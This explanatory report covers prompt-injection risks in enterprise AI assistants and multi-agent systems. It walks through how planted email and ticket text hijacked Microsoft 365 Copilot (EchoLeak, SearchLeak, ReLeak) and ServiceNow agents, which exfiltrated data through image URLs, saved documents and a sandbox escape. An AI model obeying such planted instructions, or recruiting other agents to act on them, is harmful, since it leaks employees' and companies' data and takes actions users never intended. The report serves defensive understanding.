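# Security risks of enterprise AI assistants and multi-agent systems that read and act on outside content

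## How company assistants come to obey outsiders' text

An enterprise assistant, or copilot, is an AI system that answers questions and does tasks for employees using the organisation's own data. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office programs. An enterprise assistant is built on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A language model that also chooses and carries out steps with software tools, such as sending mail or changing a record, is an agent. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task by passing messages, results or assignments to one another, and a component called the orchestrator decides which agent does which part.

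Much of the content in a company's mailboxes, ticket queues and shared folders is external, meaning that someone other than the assistant's user or operator wrote it. An outsider can put instructions for the assistant into this content, and the assistant may carry them out with the employee's access rights. An assistant that writes notes, sends messages and assigns work can then spread the consequences further.

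### From a request to an answer

Suppose an outside supplier of copier paper emails an office a new price list. An employee asks the company's assistant to read the week's supplier mail and reorder whatever is running low. The assistant can read the mail but cannot place orders, so it passes the reordering to a purchasing agent that can.

Microsoft's documentation describes how its Copilot answers an employee's request, or prompt. Copilot searches the data that the employee has permission to open and adds what it finds to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The enlarged prompt goes to the language model, which writes a response. Software then processes the response before the employee sees it, and Microsoft lists further searches, security and privacy checks, and "command generation" at this stage. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists emails,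 files, chats, meetings, the public web and anything the employee attaches as material for grounding.

Tools work in a similar loop. The model writes the name of a tool and the details to give it, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. In the paper example, the purchasing agent serves as the assistant's tool. The assistant writes a short assignment, and the purchasing agent receives it as a prompt and places an order.

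Copilot can open only what the signed-in employee can open. This stops employees from using it to read payroll files they are not allowed to see, but it protects much less against outsiders. A supplier without an account cannot open any company files, but the supplier's email is legitimately in the employee's mailbox. When Copilot reads that email, it also has access to everything else the employee can open.

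### One stream of text

The trouble arises during grounding, when the application joins the external text to the employee's request and gives the model the combination (Microsoft, 2025). Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the words and word fragments that a model takes in. The model receives the employee's sentence about reordering paper and the supplier's sentences about paper prices as one sequence.

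Databases once had a problem that looks the same, called SQL injection. Many websites paste what a visitor types into a command written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If a careless program pastes in a piece of SQL that a visitor entered as a name, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats that text as a value, even if it reads like a command.

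In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no internal separation between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". Application designers can label the supplier's email as data and train the model to give labelled data less weight. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but neither gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C objects that the resemblance leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix.

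One experiment partly tests this diagnosis. Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, its embedding. In a conventional model, a word starts with the same embedding whether it appears in the employee's request or the supplier's email, and the model has to infer the difference from context. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave tokens different embeddings in instructions and in data. They split each data token's list into pairs and rotated each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate, so an outsider cannot remove the mark by clever wording.

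They then trained several open models in the ordinary way, with no examples of attacks, and measured the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. Averaged over the models, the rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. These were small models without safety training, tested on single exchanges, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a commercial assistant. The missing mark does seem to be part of the cause, but many attacks still worked when it was supplied. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* accordingly tells designers to expect that some will succeed.

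### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model later reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. In the paper example, the supplier's email would contain the price list and a passage meant to make the assistant order larger packs than the office needs. An attacker can hide text from human readers, so the employee might never see the passage, but the attack can also work with visible text, even in a plain text file.

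Indirect injection differs from "jailbreaking," in which an employee coaxes the assistant into writing something the vendor forbids. In an indirect injection, the employee does nothing wrong and is usually the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the subject because they think a model's embarrassing output is its vendor's problem.

The definition is awkward because the employee wants the supplier's email to influence the assistant. If the email reports that the usual packs are out of stock, the order should change. Microsoft acknowledges that the whole reason for including any text in the input is to influence the output, and it counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security effect, such as a data leak or an action the user did not intend. So a defender cannot just look for emails that changed what the assistant did. The assistant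 should use the supplier's facts without obeying the supplier's commands, but both come in the same prose.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the problem indirect prompt injection and gave the first full account of it. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches text for the model, anyone who can write that text can use it to attack the application. They built a mock chat application with tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up addresses and storing notes. They also tried Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the web page the user had open.

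Text planted in the page steered Bing Chat, and usually kept steering it for the rest of the session. Bing Chat let through requests from a page that it blocked when a user typed them. The planted text could be vague. In one test it contained only an instruction to persuade the user, and the chatbot came up with the small talk and flattery on its own. Many of these demonstrations used the real Bing Chat, while others, such as those with email and stored notes, used the mock application with prepared content. They show that each effect can happen, but not how often. Even in these demonstrations, injections against a code-completion tool lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

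It is hard to say how common the attack is outside tests. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third time running. But on recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had found easier methods.

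### The confused deputy

The general pattern is older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's staff let its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, write to a system directory so that it could store statistics about its own use. The same directory held the customers' billing records. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one day a user gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions instead, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

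A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Nobody had broken into anything at Tymshare, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to specify which one to use. His remedy was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user would give the compiler the key to the output file, so a user without a key to the billing file could not make the compiler write there.

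An assistant that reads supplier mail is like the compiler, and the supplier is like the user who knows the name of the billing file. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, includes a confused-deputy scenario, according to TechInformed.

The assistant is somewhat harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, though. The compiler held the user's file name and its own in separate places in its code, so a designer could attach a different right to each. The assistant receives the employee's instructions and the supplier's in one stream. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises limiting what a confused one can do. The paper example has two deputies in a row, the assistant and the purchasing agent. Neither the supplier nor the assistant has authority to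 order anything, but the purchasing agent does, and it takes assignments from the assistant.

### Willison's three conditions for data theft

Willison reduced the risk of data theft to a combination of three capabilities, which he called the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content,
- a way to communicate with the outside.

If an assistant can access private information, read outsiders' text and send messages out, an outsider can write instructions that cause it to find the information and send it to them. The theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of these abilities. For example, suppose an office's assistant can open contracts with competing paper suppliers, read email from one of them and send replies. That supplier could, in principle, use instructions in an email to learn what its competitors charge.

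The condition about communication is the easiest to underestimate. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the organisation, and some are less obvious than email. When software loads an image from an outside server, it sends that server a request, which can carry data. Data can also leave through a link that the employee clicks or a comment in a public code repository. Microsoft points out that an outsider who can observe only whether the assistant used a certain tool still learns one bit of information.

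The three conditions fit the public record well. Willison lists cases from April 2023 onwards across the products of most large AI vendors. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak, a data-theft flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as its example of a hijacked assistant. Vendors fixed nearly all of Willison's cases quickly, usually by blocking the channel that carried data out. This is a reasonable repair, but it leaves the assistant as likely as before to follow planted instructions.

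That matters because theft is only one kind of harm. In the paper example, the office ends up with too many boxes of paper, but no private data leaks. The attack needed only untrusted content and an assistant with the power to act. An assistant with write access could change a supplier's details or delete a document in the same way. The 2026 OWASP list includes this under "excessive agency", which means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its work requires. The category rose from sixth place to third. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that sends colleagues a phishing link from the employee's account. The message passes the usual checks for forged senders because the sender is real.

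Willison's list is also written for a single agent, or for one user combining tools. In a multi-agent system, one agent may read outside mail, another may have access to the contracts, and a third may send messages. An auditor who checked each agent separately would find that none meets all three conditions, but the agents together do if an instruction can pass from the first agent to the others.

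### How an injection spreads

Propagation is the spread of an injected instruction, or of its effects, from the first agent to other agents, data stores or people. Sometimes the planted text is copied into a message or a note and can act again on whatever reads it. Often only its result spreads, such as a wrong number in an order, which does damage once but carries no further instructions. Propagation can take four routes.

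**To another agent.** The assistant sends the purchasing agent an assignment to buy the larger packs. This request crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights or reliability. The purchasing agent receives an ordinary assignment from another internal agent, with no sign that the quantity came from the supplier. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list forged messages between agents as a separate risk, but checking signatures would not help here because the assistant really did send the message.

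**Into memory or files.** Some assistants keep notes between sessions. If an assistant records from an email that the office prefers large packs, that preference will affect next month's order even after someone deletes the email. The effect was stronger in Greshake and colleagues' mock application, where the model stored part of the planted text in its memory, behaved normally after a reset, and came under the text's control again when the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. Microsoft has since found companies trying something similar on real assistants to get their products recommended. Shared files can preserve planted text in the same way and expose more readers to it.

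**Into another user's assistant.** The employee's assistant sends a summary of the supplier mail to a colleague in finance, whose own assistant reads it. If the planted passage survived in the summary, it could also influence this second assistant, which has the finance department's permissions and sees the message as coming from an internal sender. Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated this kind of spread with a mock email assistant that read a message, looked up the user's contacts and sent the injection to them. That makes the injected text a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. The copying is difficult because the passage must still work after the assistant rewrites it.

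Outside text can do harm through a person who trusts the assistant's answer, without a second machine. For example, an assistant that has followed an outsider's text tells an employee that large packs are the better buy, and the employee approves the order. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of this route at the digital bank Bunq. They sent a customer account two cents, with instructions in the description field of the transfer. The customer only had to ask the bank's assistant for recent transactions, and it delivered a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The report comes from the security firm that did the work, and the test had no real victims.

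This last route can also weaken the most common safeguard, supervised execution, in which a person must approve an agent's action before it happens. Microsoft relies on such approval where its other defences fall short. It works well when the employee can see exactly what they are approving, such as a draft email with its recipient and full text. It works less well when the employee sees only the assistant's description of the action, since the supplier's email may have shaped that description too. An employee who wants to know whether the office needs large packs would do better to check the supply cupboard than to rely on the assistant's description.

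## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft by email, 2025 to 2026

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published at least five ways for an outsider to steal a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Four of the five started with an email that nobody had to open. Copilot is an online service, so Microsoft could fix each flaw on its own servers, and it fixed all five before the details were published. Because the attacks all targeted the same product, it is fairly easy to see what each fix blocked and what it left open.

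### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a company that sold protection for AI systems, found the earliest of the five flaws in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, a public register of software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account.

The attacker sends an employee an email from any address. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. In the grounding step, Copilot adds the attacker's email to the model's input along with the company's documents. The model follows the instructions in the email, picks out something confidential from the rest of the input and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the confidential text out in the request.

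An attack like this is zero-click, meaning it requires nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. The employee still has to ask Copilot something, and Copilot has to retrieve that one email from a full mailbox. Aim's researchers wrote the email to look relevant to many common office questions, and Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how long a real attacker would have had to wait. The attacker could take whatever was in Copilot's input at that moment, including the conversation so far, the documents it had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the company. A question about a planned merger would therefore have leaked much more than one about the canteen menu.

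Microsoft had three safeguards in place. One was a classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions, which was meant to block them before they reached the model but let Aim's email through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of good training examples, since an injection can be written in any language or tone and on any subject.

Copilot's software also removed links to outside websites from the answer, since the employee might click one that carried private data. It removed images too, but missed some links and images.

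The remaining safeguard was a Content Security Policy, a list of the web domains from which the browser may load images. Most of these domains belonged to Microsoft, so the browser would not contact an attacker's server directly. But the list included a service of Teams, Microsoft's chat program, that would contact other websites. The browser sent the data to that service, which passed it on to the attacker.

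Microsoft calls a classifier a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to work without ruling it out, so the classifier's failure in EchoLeak is unsurprising. The failures of the link removal and the domain list are more interesting because both are fixed rules. Microsoft calls such rules deterministic defences and prefers them, where possible, for their "hard guarantees". Those guarantees cover only the cases that the rule's designer had in mind. The domain list, for example, limited which sites the browser could contact, but not which sites those sites could contact.

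Two further protections did not stop the attack. Microsoft requires a person to approve actions that could send content out of the company, such as emailing it, but Copilot did not treat displaying a picture as such an action, so it displayed the picture without approval. Copilot also normally lists the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a stranger's email, but Aim kept the email off the list. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that the employee would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

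In their timeline, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft began repairs by April and completed them in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly on 11 June. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rate the attack as easy to carry out over the internet, without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage reaches beyond the flawed component. In the same record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation and rates the attack as automatable.

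### Was it the first?

Ravia calls EchoLeak "the first known zero-click AI vulnerability", and news coverage repeated the claim, including SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical, and that EchoLeak was the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product.

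The broader version does not hold up. EchoLeak is not known to have taken data from a real victim either. It was a researchers' demonstration on a commercial product, and Greshake and colleagues had already steered the real Bing Chat with planted text in 2023. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post that takes its title from Ravia's article, Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". He does not name the products there, but his list of cases starts in April 2023.

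In the pattern that Willison describes there, the data leaves when someone clicks a link. An image that loads by itself can leak data without a click. Microsoft must already have known before January 2025 that images could do this, because the link removal and the domain list both covered them.

Later in the article, Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious content or could take only very restricted data. EchoLeak needed only an ordinary question from the victim, and it could take anything in the model's input. Willison's post does not contradict this, and "I know of no earlier case" is about the strongest form such a claim can take. The difference between the attacks matters in practice because employees can learn not to paste strange web pages into a chatbot, but they cannot stop strangers from sending them email.

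Ravia and Willison also disagree about whether this kind of attack needs a new name. Ravia proposes "LLM scope violation" for cases in which an outsider's text makes a model draw on private data without the user's consent, which is in effect Hardy's confused deputy. Willison sees no need for a new term, because the cause is still the single stream of text. Ravia argues that precise names lead to precise defences, as "stack overflow" did for one kind of memory error. That seems reasonable, though a defence against scope violations would have to track which text influenced which part of an answer, and none of Copilot's three safeguards did that.

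### SearchLeak: a link instead of an email

*SearchLeak* (2026), published in June by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack that resembles EchoLeak only in how the data gets out. The attacker sends the employee a link to Microsoft's own website. When the employee clicks, Copilot's enterprise search treats text in the link's address as the employee's request. Copilot then searches the employee's mail, calendar and files and puts what it finds into the address of an image. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the list of allowed domains and would fetch images from elsewhere, so it passed the data on.

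SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) used a link to submit the attacker's text to Copilot as if the employee had typed it, so the attack did not depend on retrieved content. Marking external email as untrusted would therefore have made no difference. It might have helped if the search page had filled in the text from the link and then waited for the employee to press Enter.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but its numerical score was only 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The gap between 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3 probably overstates the difference in danger, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, which is what careful employees and link-checking software look for. Still, an EchoLeak attack could remain in a mailbox until it took effect, without having to trick anyone into clicking.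 Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used SearchLeak maliciously.

Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt. It reported that flaw to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. The researchers write that they were surprised the technique worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have extra guardrails.

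Varonis advises companies to treat any approved site that fetches addresses supplied by others as a possible outbound channel. This advice applies equally to EchoLeak. Ravia had published Copilot's list of allowed domains in 2025, and Bing was on it. For about a year after EchoLeak, anyone could have checked whether each domain on that list would fetch supplied addresses, as the Teams service had.

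### ReLeak: three more exits

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click routes the team had found for taking data out of Copilot. As with EchoLeak, each begins with an email containing hidden instructions, which sits unread until the employee makes a legitimate request and Copilot retrieves it. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the data got out in each case.

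The route most like EchoLeak put the data in an image address, and Bing relayed it. In another, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document with a link containing confidential data, and the data left the company when Microsoft's background software later processed the document. The last used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets it write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should have no network connection. The researchers got past the restriction, and a program sent the data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) had reported in August that a malicious document could also lead to a sandbox escape.

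| Attack | How the outsider's text came in | How the data went out | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Email that Copilot retrieved | Image request, relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link that the employee clicked | Image request, relayed by Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Email that Copilot retrieved | Program running in the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
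| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Email that Copilot retrieved | Link in a saved document | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Email that Copilot retrieved | Image request, relayed by Bing | 15 November 2026 |

EchoLeak and all three ReLeak routes began in nearly the same way. A stranger's email entered the model's input alongside the company's private data, and the model followed instructions in the email. Faisal reports that, according to Cato, Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three ReLeak routes.

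The way the data got out did change. The file and code routes sent it through places that the 2025 safeguards did not cover, so even fixing everything EchoLeak exposed would have left both routes open. Link removal applies to the answer the employee sees, not to saved documents. The list of allowed domains restricts the employee's browser, but not Microsoft's background software or a program running in a sandbox.

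Copilot has these exits because it can save documents and run programs as well as answer questions. Those functions are useful, so Microsoft cannot close them off as it could an obscure Teams service, but an individual office can ask whether it needs them. An employee who wants a summary of the week's mail from paper suppliers does not need a code interpreter. If Copilot had handled that request without one, the sandbox flaw would not have mattered. The principle of least privilege, giving each user, agent or tool only the access its task needs, applies to functions as well as folders.

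The Bing route is harder to excuse because Microsoft had already seen two attacks in which an approved Microsoft service carried data past the domain list, and the second had also used Bing. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, and Cato sent its three reports between 29 July and 20 August, so data could again be taken out through Bing within about two months of the fix, though possibly through a different part of Bing.

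### Has there been too little progress?

Cato, quoted by Faisal, concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft's published account of its defences gives a rather different impression.

That account appeared in July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak disclosure, and sorts the defences into three groups. To prevent injections, Microsoft gives the model standing instructions and uses Spotlighting, which marks or re-encodes outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. To detect them, it uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. The third group is meant to limit the damage when injections get past both. Administrators can restrict which files Copilot may use, Microsoft blocks known ways of getting data out, and users must approve certain actions. Microsoft compares this group to the protections in ordinary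 software that keep a memory error from becoming a usable attack.

Microsoft has also invited outsiders to attack its products. It hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot and reports that it resolved the problems Casaba found. More than 800 people tried to break injection defences in a public contest, and Microsoft released over 370,000 of their attempts for other researchers to use. This partly addresses the shortage of training examples that Ravia complained of, although contest entries may not closely resemble a patient attacker's emails.

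The most relevant changes came in the summer of 2026 and apply to the email itself. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a customer notice dated 9 July, announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would look for prompt injections in incoming mail. When Defender identifies one with high confidence, it quarantines the message before an assistant can read it, as it would a serious phishing attempt. Microsoft began a public preview in early July and planned the full release for early September. The detector is still a probabilistic defence, and it is unclear whether it would have caught Cato's emails.

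The other change is a fixed rule. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that an administrator can now stop Copilot from using external email when it answers, including messages already in the mailbox. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. With this rule in place, the stranger's email would not reach the model's input, so the attack would fail however many ways Copilot had to send data out.

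The rule therefore changes how outside text can reach Copilot, but it also blocks legitimate uses. The employee in the paper example wanted Copilot to read suppliers' price lists, which arrive as external email. An office that turns the rule on loses that use of the assistant. If it leaves the rule off, it again depends on detection and on blocking the routes by which data could leave. Detection also has a gap, because the quarantine comes only with Microsoft's more expensive licences. Office365ITPros points out that Copilot can also read shared mailboxes, such as a common address for invoices, if the employee has access to them. A company that licenses its staff but not the shared mailbox may have left out the address that receives the most email from strangers.

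Microsoft writes that when someone reports a flaw, it looks beyond the specific issue to the general class, "including variants". Its example is a leak through images that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported, after which Microsoft blocked that way of getting data out. The claim looks too generous given the later cases. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one ReLeak route all took data out through images, relayed by a Microsoft service on the approved list, which makes them variants in the ordinary sense of the word. The file and code routes are less damaging to the claim, since a link in a saved document is very different from an image in a chat window.

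Repair times have improved only slightly, if at all. Microsoft took roughly four months to fix EchoLeak, from January to May 2025. Based on the dates of Cato's reports, the sandbox repair for ReLeak took four to seven weeks, and the other two repairs took about twelve to sixteen weeks. Microsoft evidently moved faster on the sandbox flaw, which it rated critical.

Nobody has identified a victim. Microsoft confirmed, by Ravia's account, that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knows of no attacks that used ReLeak. Microsoft runs the service and is well placed to look, so its finding is some evidence that nobody exploited EchoLeak, especially as any sender of email could have used the flaw for four months. But a theft could have gone unnoticed, because the victim would have seen at most a broken image and the traffic passed through Microsoft's own services. Customers who wanted to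 check would have needed old Copilot audit logs, which Microsoft keeps for up to 180 days on its standard plan and for a year or more on its premium plan. On the day EchoLeak was disclosed, the standard logs reached back only to mid-December 2024, weeks before Aim found the flaw.

A list of disclosures is also a poor measure of progress, because researchers publish the attacks that work. If Cato's team tried fifty ideas in 2025 and five hundred in 2026 to find the same number of flaws, Copilot would have become much safer, but the list would look the same. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. This is encouraging, but Microsoft does not give a success rate for attacks either. Other reports from 2026 lengthen the list without showing whether Copilot has become safer. One example is CoSnitch, a Copilot flaw that Cybersecurity Advisors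 Network's *Week 35* (2026) describes as combining data theft with lasting changes to the assistant's memory. Running a fixed set of attacks against Copilot every few months, by a tester with no commercial interest in the results, would be more informative than finding a sixth or seventh named flaw.

Almost everyone quoted here has something to sell. Ravia's article ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails, Cato sells a range of AI security products, and Varonis and Rubrik, Lahav's employer, are also security vendors. Microsoft sells both Copilot and the licence that includes the email quarantine. There is still little reason to doubt the flaws, since Microsoft acknowledged and fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Claims that use words like "first" and "too little" call for more caution, because the fixes can't confirm them.

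Cato's complaint seems right when Copilot can read outside email, which is how most offices would want to use it. Strangers' text and private data still go into the same input, and safety still depends on finding each way data can leak out before an attacker does. Microsoft's researchers have built FIDES, a system that labels data by source and uses code to restrict where it can go, but the July 2025 account lists it under research, separately from the defences Copilot already had.

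## ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

In the Copilot attacks, one assistant both read the attacker's text and carried out the theft. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, published a test involving two agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle IT tickets, staff requests and similar records. An agent for sorting tickets read instructions planted in a ticket, and a more capable agent that happened to be on the same team carried them out.

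Costello set up the agents, the accounts and the planted ticket himself, and there is no known victim. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the finding in its ServiceNow entry, *AI Agents*, as "risk research, not an incident report". The entry records no third-party testing or audits of ServiceNow's agents, which makes Costello's account more useful than a single demonstration would normally be.

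### How agents find one another

A designer who wants several agents to share a task can put them into a workflow, which sets out in advance which agents take part. Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, also lets agents help one another without a workflow, through a feature called agent discovery. (ServiceNow has since renamed the product Otto.)

Two pieces of background software make this work. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When a task needs an agent, a component that ServiceNow calls the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. ServiceNow's Orchestrator therefore does only part of an orchestrator's usual job, because the engine assigns the tasks.

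The search covers only the team of agents attached to the channel where the conversation began, such as ServiceNow's Virtual Agent chatbot. Suppose an employee asks the chatbot to summarise a ticket and raise its priority. The summarising agent cannot change tickets, so the engine requests one that can. The Orchestrator finds one on the chatbot's team, and the employee sees only that the job was done.

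By Costello's account, one agent can find another under three conditions:

- The language model supports discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The two agents belong to the same team. Agents published to the same channel joined the same team automatically.
- The agent to be found has the status "discoverable". Publishing an agent gave it this status.

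The default settings met all three. An administrator could publish a ticket-sorting agent in March and a record-editing agent in June, for unrelated reasons, and the first could then call on the second without anyone deciding that the two should work together. Costello adds that most users, and even administrators, don't know that the engine and the Orchestrator exist.

### The ticket test

Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises incident tickets to categorise them. The other, the Record Management agent, can read, create and update tickets and related records. He also created a user with few rights, who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

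As that user, Costello filed a ticket and planted instructions in its description about a second ticket that ServiceNow's access rules kept the user from opening. The administrator then made an ordinary request for the categorising agent to work on the new ticket. The agent followed the instructions in the description, using the Record Management agent to do what it could not do itself. The contents of the restricted ticket ended up in the new one, where the low-privileged user could read them.

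AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. It is indirect prompt injection through a stored record and, like EchoLeak, it was zero-click. The attacker must be able to add text to a ticket, but in many companies every employee can do that.

The planted text did not name the Record Management agent. An attacker would not need to know which agents a company had installed, because the Orchestrator finds a suitable one. Discovery can therefore make an injection spread further than it would in a fixed workflow, where the planted text can reach only the agents that the designer chose for the task.

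The stolen text also never left ServiceNow. The attacker was a user of the same system and could read the text in a ticket, so the attack didn't need the outbound channel on Willison's list. No control on outbound web traffic, including Microsoft's list of approved image domains, would have blocked it.

Costello briefly describes other tests, in some of which the planted text led an agent to give a malicious user new roles, including the administrator role. On an installation that could send email, Costello could also have the contents of records emailed out. The possible damage depended on which tools the team's agents had. He does not report how often any of these attacks worked. Measuring that requires controlled tests of agent chains.

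ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, a post by a ServiceNow employee using the name MdKamranA, describes how a recent version works. A fast classifier scores each input, and a larger language model reviews whatever the classifier flags. Customers choose how sensitive the filter is and whether it blocks suspicious text or only records it. Costello does not say which settings he used, which weakens his test as evidence against the filter. Still, planted text that asks for ordinary ticket work must be hard to tell from a real request. The post also describes a planned check that would look up whether a request has the authorisation it claims. That might not have helped either, because the administrator was allowed to read and update both tickets.

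### Whose rights the agents used

ServiceNow's access rules blocked the low-privileged user from opening the closed ticket directly. They did not stop the agents, because the agents were acting as the administrator.

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* distinguishes between who may start an agent and what the agent may do once it is running. An access rule on the agent determines who may start it. What it may do depends on the identity it runs under, which by default is the "dynamic user", meaning whoever or whatever started it. When one component starts another, ServiceNow checks the second component's access rule against the identity the first was running under.

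In the test, the administrator started the categorising agent, so it ran with the administrator's rights. The Record Management agent joined with the same rights, which allowed it to read the closed ticket and write in the open one. The system did not check the low-privileged user's rights for either action, because that user had only written the text that the first agent read. To stop the copying, an access rule would have had to take the ticket's author into account.

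This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. Both agents had the administrator's privileges and differed only in their tools, so a company that checked for a difference in privileges between its agents would have found none. The person with low privileges was the one who wrote the ticket. Press reports sometimes wrongly describe the attack as weak agents recruiting strong ones. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, for example, has "low-privileged agents" recruiting "higher-privileged ones".

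The default is a reasonable way to keep employees from using an agent to open records that are closed to them, as Copilot's permissions also do. ServiceNow's alternative is the "AI user", a fixed identity with its own roles. Administrators can use it to give an agent more access than the person who starts it has, which could increase the risk. A fixed identity with very few roles would be safer than running the agent with an administrator's access, but the agent might then fail at the administrator's legitimate requests.

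### Intended behaviour or unsafe default

ServiceNow told Costello that its product was behaving as intended. According to The Hacker News, the company changed its documentation to state the risks of these settings more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* (2026) also reports that ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour as a design choice. The headline refers to a different flaw, as does the article's statement that ServiceNow has no evidence of exploitation.

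Costello told The Hacker News that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", and that it was alarming for that reason. The two companies agree on the facts but disagree about whether a product that works as designed can still have a security weakness.

ServiceNow's position has some merit. Customers pay for the discovery feature, and it would be much less useful if an administrator had to approve every pairing of agents. Customers can also change each of the settings involved. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) states the company's general position that agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define".

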